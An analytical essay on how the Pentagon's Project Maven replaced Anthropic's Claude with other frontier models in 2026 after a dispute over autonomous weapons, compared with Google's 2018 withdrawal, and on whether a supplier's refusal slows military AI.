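By 2026, Maven again depended on a reluctant supplier. Palantir, which does not rely on a frontier language model of its own, had built Claude into Maven's tools for searching documents and querying data in plain language. No other frontier model was available on the classified networks where Maven runs. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

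On 27 February Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026) reported the same day that Palantir used Claude for its most sensitive military work and would probably need a deal with one of Anthropic's competitors.

The military kept using Claude in the meantime. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post's sources, reported that Claude was still a key part of the campaign in Iran through its use in Maven, which was identifying targets and ranking them in real time. On 17 March Stanley said the Pentagon would need more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary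 who had negotiated with Anthropic, said classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" and that he could not simply switch on a few other models.

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August, four days after the six months ran out, the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work.

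On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. The Maven and Palantir part had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, cites Bloomberg for the same figure, which also comes from Michael. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests, so the last 10% could have been a few minor programs or the hardest ones to convert.

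The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had finished removing Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report published the next day, credits the BBC and adds that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran about two months late because so many systems contained Claude, though the dates suggest a delay of five or six weeks. It is unclear whether the BBC's account covers the National Security Agency, which had reportedly begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in the year.

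Michael said the change had "been great" and that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had pushed for the change, so he is hardly neutral. But an unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official mostly attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as access to email and the ability to build agents. Neither remark shows which model makes fewer mistakes about targets, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison.

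### How much delay each withdrawal caused

A withdrawal interrupts military work only if the old supplier stops before a new one is ready. If a replacement takes seven months to install and the old supplier stays that long, the military has extra work but no gap. Both companies' products stayed in use long enough that there was no known gap.

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Company announces its decision | 1 June 2018 | 26 February 2026 |
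| Service ends | March 2019 | By 5 October 2026 |
| Who took over | Xnor.ai for the algorithms, Palantir for the map | OpenAI, xAI and Google |
| Known interruption | None | None |
| Likely delay | A few months to a year | Almost none for existing uses, up to about six months for new ones |

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how long Google's departure delayed Maven, because the project's budget is classified and it has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. The delay to image recognition was probably small, since Google's software stayed in use, though Maven lost the improvements Google's engineers would have made. The delay to the map is harder to judge, but a few months to a year seems most likely, and there may have been none. If Google had agreed in late 2017 to build the map and had finished almost at once, the military could have had it about two years before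 the 18th Airborne Corps began its tests in 2020. But Google would have needed much of that time to build it, and Cukor was already working with Palantir in 2018.

The dates for Claude are better documented. The military kept using it in Iran, and Michael's "months ago" suggests that Maven had switched by about July. Existing work therefore lost little except the time engineers spent replacing the model. The switch may also have delayed new uses, because staff who could have added features were rebuilding old ones.

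Anthropic's refusal to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons may not have delayed those weapons at all. Within hours, OpenAI signed a contract with a much weaker limit, so any delay came from getting its models running on classified networks, which took a few months. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have planned to put any frontier model in such a weapon during those months, so there may have been no project to delay.

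In November 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Maven under Work, called Google's exit "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine" and was glad that it had not happened "on the verge of a conflict or a crisis", as FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven* reported. Anthropic's refusal came much closer to what he feared. Even then the military had no gap, because it kept using Claude despite the break.

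### Companies that choose this work

Many companies want to build military AI, including weapons that need little human control. Palantir supplies targeting software. Anduril makes drones, missiles and the software that links them. Shield AI makes software that flies aircraft without GPS or a connection to an operator. The German company Helsing makes strike drones and AI for fighter jets.

Palantir's argument is mainly about who should decide. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote in the opening letter of its 2020 share prospectus that Silicon Valley's engineers "do not know more about how society should be organized or what justice requires". On this view, a company should give soldiers the tools an elected government has sent them to use. Hegseth made the same argument against Anthropic in 2026.

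Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey has argued that the United States should arm its allies so heavily that nobody wants to attack them. He also argues that autonomy can make weapons more discriminating. In a 2024 talk he asked where the moral high ground was in a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a weapon is more ethical because it can't tell targets apart. But it doesn't help militaries choose between an autonomous drone and the same drone with a person approving its targets, a choice they would face more often than one between an autonomous drone and a landmine.

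People who worked on Maven make similar claims. One of them saw American forces fire on their own side in 2011 and told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". He added that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but it can, since more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. His first claim is more plausible, because software that tracks friendly troops could warn a tired crew, though the crew could still make the final decision.

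General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps while it was helping Ukraine, expects that "all this stuff will become automated" and that America will have no choice: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." If Russia or China fields weapons that react faster than people can, an army that waits for human approval may lose. This is a serious reason to develop autonomous weapons, though it is stronger for shooting down missiles or fighting while communications are jammed than for attacking a truck.

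These companies also describe limits, mostly about keeping a person responsible. Shield AI co-founder Brandon Tseng said in 2024 that nobody in the United States wanted weapons in which an algorithm makes the final decision to kill. Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens has said that an accountable person should be involved in every potentially lethal decision. Helsing says that it works only for democracies and that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions on its HX-2 drone.

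The word "on" matters a lot, because Directive 3000.09 already counts a supervised weapon as autonomous. Stephens's limit is also loose, because a commander who sends a drone to hunt in a valley counts as an accountable person. Tseng's is the clearest, but it was a prediction about what Congress and the military want, and a company can abandon it when its customers change their minds. All of these limits are the companies' own statements, as Google's old principles were.

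Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so a European company such as Helsing would have only its contract to rely on if it refused a military use.

### The demand for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon plans to buy a great deal of what these companies make. Its latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Kraus. The four AI companies' prototype awards of July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, about 1.5% of that amount.

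On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. He said it would have "service-like authorities", presumably meaning that it could buy equipment and train people somewhat as the Army or Navy does. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that each military department will also create careers for specialists in robotic warfare. An interim team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

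West and Strasiser describe the mission as working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", according to the memo that Vincent obtained. Much of this equipment may not be autonomous in the directive's sense. A cheap drone that a soldier steers through a video headset is also unmanned, and the $54 billion explicitly includes remotely operated systems. But a command whose purpose is autonomous warfare will want to need fewer people per drone, because flying thousands of drones would otherwise take thousands of pilots.

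Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, which will identify the technologies the military needs for future wars. Michael is leading its creation, and its co-directors are Luckey, Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House. Musk, whose company SpaceX supplies the Pentagon with Grok, signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Karp's argument for leaving such choices to elected governments is less convincing when the government asks its suppliers' executives which technologies it needs.

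### Whether refusing only changes the supplier

Maven's history largely supports the view that the work continues when a supplier leaves. After Google left, the work passed to a company with no objection to it, and the programme went from labelling objects in drone video to helping strike 1,000 targets in a day. Anthropic's refusal then led the Pentagon to use OpenAI's and xAI's models for the same targeting work. Anthropic had been willing to do that work, so its exclusion removed Claude from uses the company accepted because of a dispute over a use that may never have arisen.

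The argument also creates a problem for those who condemn companies for leaving. Robert Work, who had created Maven, said at a conference in June 2018 that Google's withdrawal put American lives at risk, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). If another company could take over with little delay, the risk was small. Similarly, Michael can't easily claim both that the move away from Claude has "been great" and that Anthropic's terms were a grave danger to the military. He could reply that the danger came from depending on one supplier and ended once the Pentagon had several, but the Pentagon could have added suppliers without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

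A supplier's refusal raises costs. The Pentagon had to rebuild its classified systems around new models during a war, and it missed its own deadline. Nobody has published the total cost, and the Pentagon would have had to spend part of it anyway. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the best model changes from month to month.

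Losing a supplier will probably disrupt the Pentagon less next time. Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded with any one model", and Palantir says its software can work with many models. Anthropic's competitors lagged behind it in specialised government work in February 2026, but by September their models were running inside Maven. Anthropic's technical lead gave it some bargaining power for about half a year, and its refusal encouraged the Pentagon to make sure no other supplier would have as much.

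There is less evidence that refusing improves the terms other companies get. Anthropic's refusal may have led OpenAI to ask for its extra language on surveillance. On weapons, refusing may have made the terms worse, since Google's departure from Maven gave the Pentagon a reason to deny Google a veto in 2026. Google is also now one of eight companies on the classified networks, so it could disrupt much less by leaving.

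A refusal would matter more if every capable supplier also refused. The staff who signed the joint letter in February 2026 understood this, but OpenAI broke from the shared position the same week. Suppliers of cheap drones and vision software would be even harder to unite, because there are many more of them and some exist to build weapons. A joint refusal has the best chance among the few companies that make frontier models, and only for uses where smaller models aren't capable enough.

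A company is not obliged to take the work just because a competitor would. An engineer who does not want to build a targeting system has a good reason to decline even if someone else will build it. But a company's refusal can keep such weapons from existing only if its competitors also refuse, and so far they have been ready to sell.
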